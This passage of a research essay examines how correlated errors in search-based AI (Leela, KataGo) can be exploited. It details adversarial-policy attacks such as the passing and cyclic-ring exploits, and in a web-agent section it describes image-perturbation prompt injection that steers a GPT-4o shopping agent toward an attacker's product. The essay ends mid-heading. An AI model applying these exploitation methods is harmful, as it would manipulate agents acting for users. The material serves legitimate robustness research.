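Large discrepancies are rare, as one would expect from a program that plays far better than any human. But in one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate.

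Fluri and colleagues then repeated the checks with 3,200 search nodes instead of 400, and the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. If the errors at the leaves were independent and normally distributed, and the search simply averaged them, the drop would have been far larger. Eight times as many leaves would shrink the error of the average by a factor of 2.8, so a discrepancy found in one position in a thousand at 400 nodes would turn up about once in 10²⁰ positions at 3,200.

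The much slower improvement is consistent with a program whose leaves share errors, or whose errors are far larger in some positions than in others. Either would make several leaves fail together more often than if their errors were independent. But MCTS does more than average its leaf evaluations, and some discrepancies may arise because one search found a decisive move that the other missed. The checks also cannot detect errors that Leela makes equally in both positions, so they do not measure how common those errors are.

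A genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered the most inconsistent positions found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. This suggests that failures cluster among similar positions, since otherwise small changes to a bad position would find failures no more often than random sampling. The algorithm could place pieces anywhere, which a player in a real game cannot do.

### When search corrects the evaluator

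If all the errors in a tree were the same, looking ahead could not correct them. In practice, looking ahead usually helps a great deal. Zhou and Riis give a chess position in which White can force mate in two by sacrificing the queen. Leela's policy head gave the sacrifice a probability of 16% and a knight move 61%. The search switched to the sacrifice after 11 nodes and found the mate after 15.

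Search can also recover when the value head is wrong. In a Nim position with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the winning move is to take the whole heap of 10. The policy head favoured four losing moves, and the value head rated one of them, taking nine, at 0.62. The winning move had only three visits after 1,024 search steps, but it had 54% of the visits after 65,536 steps and 99% after four million.

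There are exceptions. Leela missed a forced mate in five moves in a game against Stockfish, and Zhou and Riis report that it could not find the mate even after searching more than a million nodes. An alpha-beta program would typically find such a mate almost at once. KataGo's notes on its 7 × 7 Go analysis mention some "value blindness" around one line where a rare difference in scoring rules matters.

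These cases rule out the extreme version of the third view, in which one network's evaluations amount to a single evaluation. But the corrections in KataGo and Stockfish are hard to explain if the errors are completely independent. How strongly the errors are correlated probably varies a good deal between positions.

### Measuring the correlation directly

Elo gains and consistency checks are indirect evidence, and none of these experiments reports the correlation between errors at the leaves of one tree. KataGo computes a similar quantity during every search, but its documentation gives the gain in strength and not the size of the errors that KataGo corrects.

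A direct measurement could start from several thousand positions in ordinary games. Researchers would run the program's usual search on each, save the leaves, and evaluate every leaf again by a much more reliable method. Subtracting the two values gives an error for each leaf. The correlation is then the share of the variation in these errors that lies between trees:

ρ = variance between trees / (variance between trees + variance within trees)

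If every pair of leaf errors within a tree has correlation ρ, an average over *n* leaves is as accurate as one over *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent leaves. When ρ is 0.1, twenty leaves are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and a million are equivalent to only about ten.

For the decision count, researchers would have to repeat the calculation separately for the leaves after each root move, since an error common to the whole tree cancels out. They should also check the conspirators instead of random leaves, because a search tends to settle on moves that the evaluator overrates, so errors there are probably worse than average. The most useful figure would be how often all the conspirators are wrong at once, compared with the rate expected if their errors were independent.

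The hardest part is finding a reliable second evaluation. A longer search with the same network would repeat any error that persists down the line, as in a fortress, so it would miss the correlations that matter most. Exact answers avoid this problem and exist for Nim, chess positions with few pieces and some Go endgames, but these are unlike the middle-game positions where programs make most of their difficult choices. Researchers could instead use Stockfish to check Leela's leaf evaluations. That would cover ordinary positions, but it would count Stockfish's mistakes as Leela's and miss any that the two programs share.

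## Whether an opponent can steer play to positions where the evaluations fail together

A blind spot is of little use to an opponent that cannot reach it. The main test of whether an opponent can steer a program into one is the attack on KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, developed over 2022 and 2023. The researchers chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit. It was the strongest public Go program, and self-play tends to find and remove easy exploits.

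### Training against a frozen victim

In the game, the adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any player. Outside the game, it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the outputs, but it had no access to the weights. The researchers call this grey-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has it. KataGo stayed fixed throughout, as a released program usually does.

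The adversary's training resembled KataGo's own, with two changes. First, it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Second, its search sampled the opponent's moves from KataGo's policy head, whereas ordinary MCTS models them with the program's own network. The adversary could therefore find moves that work against KataGo even if a competent human would refute them.

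The adversary's network began with random weights and was small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the strongest victim. A beginner that loses every game has little to learn from, so the researchers used a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents, drawn from the networks KataGo's developers publish from every stage of its training. The adversary first played an early, weak network and moved on whenever it won more than half its games. After eleven networks it had reached the strongest, which was still playing without search. The researchers then let that network search, starting at 2 visits a move and ending at 131,072.

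The whole run took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. That is about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, which took at least 15,881 such days. The adversary played about a million games, compared with about 57 million for KataGo. The attack's share of the computing is much larger than its share of the games because the victim searches heavily, so each game takes more computing.

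### The passing exploit

The first adversary exploited a flaw in how KataGo ends a game. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them, and the player with more territory wins. The computer rules in these matches had no such removal step, so a player got no points for an area containing enemy stones unless those stones were provably dead. The adversary secured one corner and left hopeless stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on points.

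The adversary won 247 of 250 sampled games against KataGo without search. After KataGo's last move in each game, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's own value head put the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the actual 98.8%, so a network can judge these positions if it has trained on them.

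Training this adversary took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, but its exploit failed once KataGo searched even 32 positions a move. The researchers also blocked it with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a move could still matter, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They repeated the attack on the patched program, and the second adversary exploited a flaw that was much harder to remove.

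### A group that closes into a ring

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

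Most groups are shaped like a line or a branching tree. A cyclic group connects back to itself to form a ring, usually with enemy stones trapped inside. The rules treat it like any other group, so it still needs liberties or eyes. If the opponent surrounds it from outside and fills its liberties, the entire ring comes off the board.

In one game the researchers describe in detail, KataGo played black. The adversary opened poorly, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Around move 20 the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board that a strong player would write off as dead. Elsewhere it played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. KataGo surrounded the small group with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74 the adversary gradually built a second wall outside the ring, over more than a hundred moves. Until move 189 KataGo could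 have saved its ring with straightforward moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere, and the adversary won by capturing the ring.

This second adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo without search, and all 1,000 against the unpatched version. It also won most of its games against victims that searched thousands of positions a move.

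The adversary is nevertheless a weak player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it with both colours. On KGS, an online Go server, it played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. The researchers had looked for this pattern from the start, because an adversary that simply played better Go than KataGo would have beaten novices as well. Its losses to them are evidence that it wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

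The perfect score against KataGo without search cannot by itself test a conspiracy number, because KataGo then plays from its policy head alone and there is no tree whose leaves could fail together. The score does show that KataGo has a blind spot an opponent can reach. Whether many evaluations fail together in that blind spot depends on how KataGo rates the positions that follow.

### How one ring spoils many evaluations

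KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of a game it is going to lose, then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, its forecasts in the games it lost were much further from the results than in self-play until about 40 or 50 moves before the end.

As with a chess fortress, the error persists from move to move, so looking ahead does not correct KataGo's evaluation unless the search happens to follow a line that settles whether the ring is captured.

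After move 189 of the game above, KataGo was lost whatever it played. At least 172 points were empty, so suppose it had 170 legal moves, looked one move ahead, and rated every resulting position at 0.99. Each move then seems to win, and all 170 estimates would have to drop below 0.5 before the root value did. The conspiracy number for that threshold is therefore 170, even though all 170 estimates are wrong for the same reason.

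A few moves earlier, KataGo could still win, but only by defending the ring. The network rates the position at about 0.99 after the defence and about 0.99 after most other moves. Only the first estimate is right. Because the error is absent when KataGo defends, it does not cancel out when the moves are compared, and it hides the difference between the winning move and the losing ones.

To check that the ring was responsible, the researchers made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The difference broke the ring but did not change the safety of any group, the best next move or the winner. Many versions of KataGo's network still gave the two positions very different values, so the ring was enough to cause the error.

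The researchers then compared the network's internal numbers for the two positions. Each main layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for each point on the board. The numbers were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original network and a later one trained on positions with rings. Those channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair, where the ring was broken before the researchers moved a stone.

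This is good evidence of a common cause, since any leaf that contains the ring would presumably affect the same few channels. The evidence comes from only a handful of positions, though, and the researchers caution that layer 26 may not be where the problem starts. The retrained network begins to differ markedly from the original at about layer 21, so the strange channels may reflect an earlier error.

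### Why a ring misleads the network

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports a hypothesis about the cause from David Wu, who created KataGo. Most of the network's layers are convolutions, which calculate each point's new values from those of nearby points, so information about a group travels along it a little further with each layer. In a line of stones, information about a liberty at one end can pass along and add to the total once. In a ring, the same information can come round again, with nothing to mark it as already counted. The network might then evaluate a ring with five liberties as if it had ten or fifteen.

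In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, Wu gives a second reason. Players learn a rule of thumb for telling a real eye from a false one, which the opponent can eventually force them to fill, by checking who holds the corner points around the eye. The rule fails for rings, where two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. People also misjudge this at first, but usually understand once somebody explains it. Rings are so rare in KataGo's training games that training did little to teach the network the exception.

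Neither explanation is certain, and Wu says that people do not fully know why networks make this mistake. Go programs sometimes overlooked that they could capture a very large group, so an earlier fix added liberty counts from a hand-written algorithm to the input of KataGo's network. That did not prevent the errors with rings.

Both explanations would make the errors at different leaves depend on each other, because the network applies one faulty method to every position and that method fails wherever there is a large ring. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019 to play against and to analyse their games, and the researchers know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them.

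### How reliably the adversary gets there

The games that the adversary lost are the most informative about steering. The researchers' Go expert examined ten of them, in which KataGo searched 1,600 positions per move. In all ten, the adversary had induced KataGo to form a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, which the network probably treats the same way. In four, the adversary then missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke through the outer wall, though mostly with moves it might have played anyway to finish a game it was winning easily.

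In this small sample, KataGo never avoided the blind spot, and any escape came only after it was already inside. This may be because KataGo's confidence makes the adversary's task easier. With a large lead in the centre, KataGo can ignore several of the adversary's moves there, and those moves become the outer wall.

A much weaker KataGo network from early in its training was harder for the adversary to beat, and the adversary's results against it got worse as it improved against the strongest network. The expert suggests that the early network plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, and some of them happen to protect the large group. It does not seem to evaluate the danger any better. A stronger program rates the defence as a waste, which is normally correct, and takes points elsewhere.

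The adversary also needs room to build a large ring, which takes a long time. It formed rings only on boards of at least 12 × 12 points, and it won only on those boards.

### Other Go programs and a human attacker

The flaw might have been specific to one set of weights, so the researchers tested the adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two independent programs modelled on DeepMind's. Both searched tens of thousands of positions a move and probably played at a superhuman level.

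| Opponent | Adversary's wins | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 | 142 | 3.5% |

These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and this adversary loses to novices. Its search still used KataGo's policy head to predict the opponent's moves, which put it at a disadvantage, so the figures probably understate how far the programs share the flaw.

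Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, showed as much by studying the adversary's games and learning to play its method without a computer's help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that was the strongest available on the server at the time. He also won after giving the bot head starts of 3, 5 and 9 stones. A professional with a nine-stone head start would win virtually every game against anyone. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions a move.

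Pelrine's games lower the estimate of how much effort an attack takes once the flaw is known. Finding the flaw took a million games and over two thousand days of computing, but a strong amateur can exploit it after some study, using an ordinary account on a Go server. The method is a general plan, so Pelrine did not have to repeat a memorised sequence that a program could avoid by varying one move.

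The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, adds Sai, Golaxy and FineArt to the programs that lose to the cyclic attack, and argues that the cause is more likely a property they share than a separate flaw in each. One candidate was the convolutional network that all of them used. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the attack also beat a program built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, and that variants of the attack still defeated later versions of KataGo. They suspect that self-play is the cause. According to Wu in the Go Magic interview, KataGo now judges the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but the underlying research problem is unsolved.

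The programmers of these Go programs worked separately, but their programs still shared a fault, as did the missile-launch programs that students wrote at separate universities. For the conspiracy number, this means that a second network's errors are not necessarily independent of the first's.

### A web agent with one value function

There is much less evidence from outside board games. The closest case is a language-model agent that uses a website for someone and searches among possible actions before acting. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, attacked such agents on 200 tasks in a test environment with a shopping site, a forum and classified advertisements.

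The attacker in these tests is another user of the site, such as a seller, and controls only their own listing. In the main version of the attack, the seller alters a product photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The photograph takes up less than 5% of the pixels on the page. The agent uses a separate captioning model to describe images, and the attacker knows this model's weights, so they can calculate an alteration that makes the caption contain a chosen message. The attack succeeds if the agent then does what the attacker wanted, for example adding that seller's product to the basket.

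The basic agent's policy model, a version of GPT-4o, reads the page and the caption and chooses an action. The captions carried the attacker's message 92% of the time, and the attack succeeded on 31% of tasks. In the search agent, the policy model proposes up to three actions, a value function scores them, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. Wu and colleagues tested each component with and without the attack.

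| Policy model | Value function | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | None | 31% |
| Attacked | Not attacked | 26% |
| Attacked | Attacked | 38% |
| Not attacked | Attacked | 8% |

An uncorrupted value function filters out some of the bad actions. When the attack reaches both the policy model and the value function, the search agent does worse than an agent that doesn't search, because the policy model proposes the attacker's action more often and the value function tends to score it highly. Wu and colleagues conclude that exploring more makes an agent easier to exploit. Even with an untouched policy model, the attack succeeded on 8% of tasks, because the search brings up unlikely actions and a corrupted score can promote one of them.

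The differences are modest. Five percentage points on 200 tasks is ten tasks, so chance could explain part of the gain from a clean value function. Their direction still fits the third view, since one manipulated input reached both the part of the agent that proposes actions and the part that checks them, and the check no longer helped.

This is a weak test of the conspiracy number, however, because the search looks only one step ahead and compares at most three scores, so changing a single score can be enough to change the choice. The decision count is 1, so the attacker never has to corrupt many evaluations at once. Wu and colleagues report how often the attack succeeded, but not how the individual scores changed. The altered photograph may have raised the score of one bad action or distorted all three scores.

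## Whether more search raises the number of errors an attacker needs

The web agent compared at most three scores before it acted, but a Go program can evaluate millions of positions for a single move. With more evaluations, an attacker might have to corrupt more of them, so a longer search ought to be harder to fool. KataGo's games against the ring-building adversary test this well because the researchers varied KataGo's search from none to ten million visits per move.

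### Counting errors in an average

MCTS averages the values below each move, so the natural counterpart of the decision count is the smallest number of those values that must change to bring the chosen move's average level with the next-best move's.

Suppose move A has 3,000 visits, every one of them worth 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the rival move B averages 0.5. An error can lower a value to 0 at worst. If *n* of A's values fall to 0, A's average becomes 0.6 × (3,000 − *n*) / 3,000, which equals 0.5 when *n* is 500. In general,

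errors needed = visits × gap between the averages / size of each error

If no error is larger than 0.2, the attacker needs 1,500 of them. If every error is smaller than 0.1, no number of errors can close the gap.

The number of errors needed grows in proportion to the visits, so 30,000 visits to A would require 5,000 errors. If the errors were independent, more visits would make an attack far less likely to succeed. Suppose each of A's values has a 5% chance of wrongly being 0. With 30 visits, the chance of at least the five errors needed to close the gap is about 1.6%. With 300 visits, the chance of at least the 50 errors needed is about one in ten trillion.

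The formula simplifies the search by treating the tree as frozen, assuming that every visit evaluates a different position, and ignoring how changed values redirect the search.

MCTS plays the move with the most visits, so changing the values in a frozen tree would not change the move. Levelling the averages matters because a continued search would then start sending more visits to B. The search formula in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* adds a bonus to each move's average. The bonus is proportional to the policy head's probability for the move and shrinks as the move collects visits. Once the search finds a strong reply to A, that reply soon takes up most of A's visits, and A's average can collapse without 500 separate discoveries.

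This redirection also means that some attacks need fewer errors than the formula suggests. If B has only 200 visits, inflating 40 of its values from 0.5 to 1 is enough to bring it level with A. The search would then visit B more often, and B would stay level only if many of the new values were inflated too. Making the right move look bad can take even fewer errors, because the search rarely visits moves that look bad and so rarely corrects its estimates of them. A tiny policy probability had the same effect on the winning move in Nim.

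The visit count also overstates the number of distinct positions. KataGo reuses a stored evaluation when two move orders reach the same position, or when it already evaluated a position on its previous turn. David Wu estimates that this typically saves 20% to 50% of the computation in a search, so 3,000 visits may need 1,500 to 2,400 new evaluations. Only repeats within one tree lower the number of errors an attacker needs, but Wu's estimate combines them with evaluations reused from the previous turn.

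### How the original attack fared against longer searches

The table compares the adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo with the formula's prediction. The last column assumes that the best move always gets 3,000 out of every 4,096 visits and that the values are the same as in the example.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | – |
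| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 500 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | about 122,000 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | about 1.2 million |

The adversary did about as well against the patched version, winning 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Ten million visits is far more than anyone would normally use, since it takes over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits.

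KataGo loses less often when it searches more. With only 50 games, the adversary's true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 84% is well below 97.3%. This improvement is tiny compared with the growth in the last column. If the adversary had to cause each wrong evaluation separately, it would have had no chance of winning well before KataGo reached a million visits.

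A comparison with ordinary opponents also suggests that extra search helps KataGo much less against the adversary. The researchers estimate that a fiftyfold increase in search, from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, adds about 834 Elo points to the strength of one KataGo network, with similar gains for other networks. Extending that trend from 4,096 visits to ten million gives about 1,660 points. An ordinary opponent that won 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits would then win about one game in 400. The adversary's win rate fell only from 97.3% to 72%, which corresponds to about 460 points. The comparison is rough because the trend may well flatten at such high visit counts.

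The figures for the longest searches also don't cleanly measure how much search helps. KataGo's search ran on 10 parallel threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million so that the games would finish in a reasonable time. At a fixed number of visits, extra threads tend to make a program weaker, so the 72% may overstate the adversary's success against the best possible search of that size.

Other features of the test favoured KataGo. KataGo searched far more than it had during the adversary's training, and the adversary modelled KataGo without search, which becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. In five of the nine games the adversary lost at a million visits, it had a winning position but let KataGo's ring escape. The researchers replayed those five positions with an adversary that also simulated KataGo's search. It found the winning move in two positions when it simulated 10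 visits, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000. Winning all five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%. Some of the apparent benefit of search therefore came from the adversary's poor model of its opponent, and KataGo had misjudged the ring in those games too.

### What longer searches cost the attacker

Search increased the computing needed to train the attack. According to Tseng and colleagues, the first version of the adversary that could beat KataGo playing without search had used 164 days of V100 computing. An adversary trained for about 750 days won 65% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and one trained for about 1,206 days won 94%. Raising KataGo's search from nothing to 4,096 visits therefore multiplied the computing needed for a reliable attack by about seven. Part of that increase comes from the training games themselves, because KataGo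 uses more computing per move when it searches.

A similar pattern appears in *Approximate exploitability* (2020), by Timbers and colleagues. They trained adversaries against a copy of AlphaZero, using a search that took the opponent's move probabilities into account, as the KataGo adversary's did. The method did much better in Go than in chess. In Go it found a highly effective exploit however much AlphaZero searched, but took significantly longer to find one when AlphaZero searched more. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the adversary won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. That paper's estimates of this AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman.

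That exploit used the way AlphaZero's network handles scoring at the end of the game, and the passing exploit against KataGo used a similar weakness. The passing exploit was far more fragile. KataGo lost 15% of its games to it at 8 visits, and 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search. At 16 visits, even the simulating adversary won only 8%.

A small amount of search was probably enough because MCTS scores a finished game by its actual result instead of the network's estimate. If KataGo passes and the adversary passes in reply, the game is over. That position is only two moves away, so a few dozen visits can reach it. The search then keeps returning to it because passing is the adversary's best reply, however confident the network is about the surrounding positions. But the passing adversary had trained only against KataGo without search, whereas Timbers and colleagues trained their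 adversary against opponents that searched. A scoring exploit may survive much more search if the attacker trains against opponents that search.

Search also removes some errors that no opponent could cause in a real game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an experiment by Lan and colleagues (2022), who added two carefully chosen moves to a position. The moves barely changed KataGo's estimate of who was winning when it used 800 visits, but they led it to play badly when it used fewer than 50. The altered positions are unrealistic because the recent moves, which KataGo's network also sees, implied that KataGo had just played a poor move. These errors disappear within a few hundred visits, whereas the errors about rings can survive millions.

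### Replaying the decisive positions

Win rates depend on other effects of search as well as on how KataGo judges a position. For example, KataGo might build fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better. To reduce this problem, Pelrine chose one position from each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win, and Pelrine favoured positions with clearly right and clearly wrong moves. The researchers then gave KataGo more search and recorded the move it ranked highest.

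| Visits | Right move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move postpones the fight. The first row contains only losing moves because the positions came from lost games, so a second search of the same size might have corrected one or two by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole trend. More search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, but correcting eight positions out of ten took about 300 times the original search.

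These games came from an older version of the adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The fully trained adversary seems to hide its traps better. The researchers compared 25 games won by the older adversary with 25 that the fully trained one won against KataGo at ten million visits. In each game they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the earliest possible capture of the ring, including any delaying moves by KataGo. The mean was 6.36 moves in the games with less search and 8.36 in those with more, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

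The researchers conclude that the adversary partly offsets extra search by setting up more complex positions. Selection could also explain some of the difference, because the second sample contains only games that KataGo lost despite searching ten million positions. If the search had let KataGo escape exactly the quarter of traps with the shortest delays, the mean would have risen by a little over one move even if the adversary had not changed its play. The researchers think this effect is too small to matter much, since the adversary still won most of its games.

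Longer delays make a trap harder to see, but the number of moves is only a rough guide to how much search it takes. Six of the 25 games with less search had a delay of only three moves, while none of the games with more search had a delay shorter than five. The researchers also replayed the six short traps. KataGo still chose a losing move in all six at 5,000 visits. It got two right at 50,000 visits, four at 250,000 and five at 500,000. The last one took more than a million visits, and KataGo found the right move at 2.5 million. On this small sample, traps with a delay of three moves were no easier than the first ten positions.

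The hardest test used five randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions a move. The researchers found the last position in each game where KataGo could still win and had it search that position with a billion visits, around a hundred times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. Under the formula, an attacker should need over a hundred million wrong evaluations to mislead a search of a billion visits.

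### Diluting the errors or searching past them

Extra search could correct KataGo in two ways. It could add new evaluations, which are often right and so pull the average back towards the truth. Or it could extend some lines beyond the blind spot, to positions that the network judges correctly because the ring has been captured or is plainly about to be.

The count under averaging assumes that more search dilutes errors. This holds when errors are independent, because the proportion of wrong evaluations then settles close to the network's error rate as the search grows. In the example, errors must affect a sixth of A's visits to close the gap, whether there are 300 visits or three million. If the error rate is 5%, more visits make it less likely that a sixth of them are wrong. But if the network misjudges nearly every position that contains the ring, new visits are wrong about as often as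 old ones, so the number of errors the ring causes rises as fast as the number needed.

If search works by going beyond the blind spot, it has to reach a position that shows the ring's capture. While all the moves look equally good, the bonus in the search formula leads MCTS to divide its visits in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. Suppose the adversary can capture the ring only by a series of moves that the policy head gives a probability of 5% each, and ignore KataGo's own moves in between. The search first reaches the end of a line with three such moves after about 8,000 visits. A line with six takes about 64 million, and one with eight takes about 26 billion. Increasing the search from 4,096 visits to ten million therefore lets it follow fewer than three more of these moves.

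This is only an illustration, but it accounts for many of the recorded results. An adversary that trained against more search could cancel a large increase in visits by adding two or three moves to which KataGo's policy head gives a low probability. A billion visits could fail for the same reason. It also explains why a delay of three moves might be no easier to search through than a delay of six. The policy head gives obvious replies to threats a high probability, so they lengthen the delay but require few extra visits, whereas a single low-probability move can require many.

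The adversary's training history fits too. After about 220 million training steps, it consistently beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, but won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. In the attacks it used then, KataGo could usually save its stones until the move before the capture. Successful attacks at 4,096 visits seemed to need a delay of at least three moves, and the adversary began to win consistently against longer searches only when it learned to build rings with longer delays. If extra search mainly diluted the network's errors, there would be no obvious reason for the delay to matter.

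Tseng and colleagues also report that their Go program, built on a vision transformer, misjudged a position with a ring on an 11 × 11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. At 2,048 visits the figure was 6.5%. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the program gave White a 1.7% chance at only 512 visits. If the later visits to the original position had been as likely to be wrong as the earlier ones, the estimate would have stayed near 80%, so some of the later visits must have reached positions that the network judged very differently.

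The estimate also fell further than a plain average allows. If the first 512 visits averaged 79.9%, they would keep the average over 2,048 visits at or above about 20%, so the program must have given less weight to some of its earlier evaluations, as KataGo's search does with leaves it rates as unreliable. The formula for the number of errors needed is therefore only approximate for real programs, and the true number could be larger or smaller.

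Tseng and colleagues also compared ring attacks with the gift attack, an exploit they found in a retrained version of KataGo. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo has to look only a small, fixed number of moves ahead to see this damage, whereas the decisive mistake in a ring attack can come almost any number of moves before the capture. The gift attack won 91% of its games at 512 visits but became much weaker beyond about 1,024, while ring attacks kept working at far higher visit counts. The researchers note that the gift attack also requires KataGo to search the area enough to want to play the losing move, but not enough to see the consequences. This balance becomes harder to strike as the search grows, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance to the damage.

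The results fit searching past the blind spot much better than they fit dilution. Extra visits help most where a search can quickly reach a settled result, as in the passing exploit, and least where the adversary can push that result further away. Dilution may still matter for the scattered errors of ordinary games, where KataGo gains steadily from more search, and it could explain why a few hundred visits removed the errors that Lan and colleagues provoked. But nobody recorded which leaves were misevaluated in these experiments, so this conclusion is inferred from the moves KataGo chose and the games it lost.

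### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test the explanations by limiting how deep KataGo may search. They would start from positions like the ten that Pelrine chose and stop the search from adding any position more than, say, four moves ahead. They would then raise the number of visits from 1,600 to 500,000, evaluating new positions wherever the limit allowed. If dilution corrects KataGo, it should find the right move more often as the visits increase, even though no line reaches the capture. If KataGo has to search past the blind spot, extra visits should make little difference until the researchers relax the limit.

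The limit would need care, because a four-move tree has a limited number of likely branches, and at high visit counts the search would use its visits on absurd moves. A second test avoids this problem. The researchers would keep KataGo at 1,600 visits but force a few dozen of them along the line that captures the ring. If KataGo then changed its move, dilution alone could not explain the change, because so few visits could not outweigh hundreds of misjudged leaves. The search would have found a reply worth following and given it more visits.

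The researchers should also save the leaves from both tests and check which ones the network misjudges. This is easier in Pelrine's positions than in ordinary play, because a strong player can tell whether the ring is lost and the researchers can confirm it by playing out the capture. They could plot the share of misjudged leaves against the number of visits. If more search helps by dilution, the share should be modest from the start, and the wrong choices should come from small samples. If it helps by searching past the blind spot, nearly all the leaves should be misjudged until some line reaches the capture, and the share should then fall sharply.

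## Whether retraining, several evaluators or proved leaves restore the count

Longer searches failed against the ring attack because one network with one flaw evaluated almost all the leaves. A defender could train the flaw out of the network, switch to a different kind of network, divide the leaves among several networks, or replace some estimates with proofs.

### Retraining KataGo on rings

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack already under way. They left the other games unchanged to preserve KataGo's strength in normal play. According to Tseng and colleagues, the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring.

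Retraining worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a KataGo using only 32 visits a move. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that after further training against the retrained networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It also won 7 of 40 games (17.5%) at 100,000 visits, although with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%.

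Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later networks. The table gives the extra computing each adversary needed, in days on a V100 graphics processor. The first adversary started from random weights, the second continued from the first, and the last two continued from the second.

| KataGo network | Extra training for the adversary | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Wins against a longer search |
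|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | 2,223 days | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 1,155 days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Search helps the retrained networks more than it helped the original one. The May 2024 network had the most retraining of the four, yet it took the fewest resources to attack and was the easiest of the retrained networks to beat. The last adversary's curriculum had coarser steps than the previous one's, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the table does not show that attacks took steadily more resources as retraining continued.

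KataGo's developer suggested a reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post that presented these results. Ring positions differ in the size of the ring, whether it has a large eye, a small one or none, the state of the group inside it, and how many liberties each group has. There are a huge number of possible combinations, and what the network learns from ordinary fights in self-play carries over poorly to them. An adversary finds one or two of the resulting mistakes, more or less arbitrarily, and has little reason to look for others.

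So the ring blind spot is better described as many smaller ones. Retraining removes some of them, but an attacker needs only one that remains.

In the earlier illustration, the evaluator misjudged every leaf in one root position in a hundred, and the program wrongly rejected move A with probability 0.0117. If retraining removed nine-tenths of that blind spot and changed nothing else, the probability would fall to about 0.0027. An attacker who tried positions at random would need about 1,000 attempts to hit the blind spot, instead of 100. But an attacker who could find the remaining blind spot and steer play into it would still make the program fail every time, so the guarantee doesn't change.

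### The gift attack

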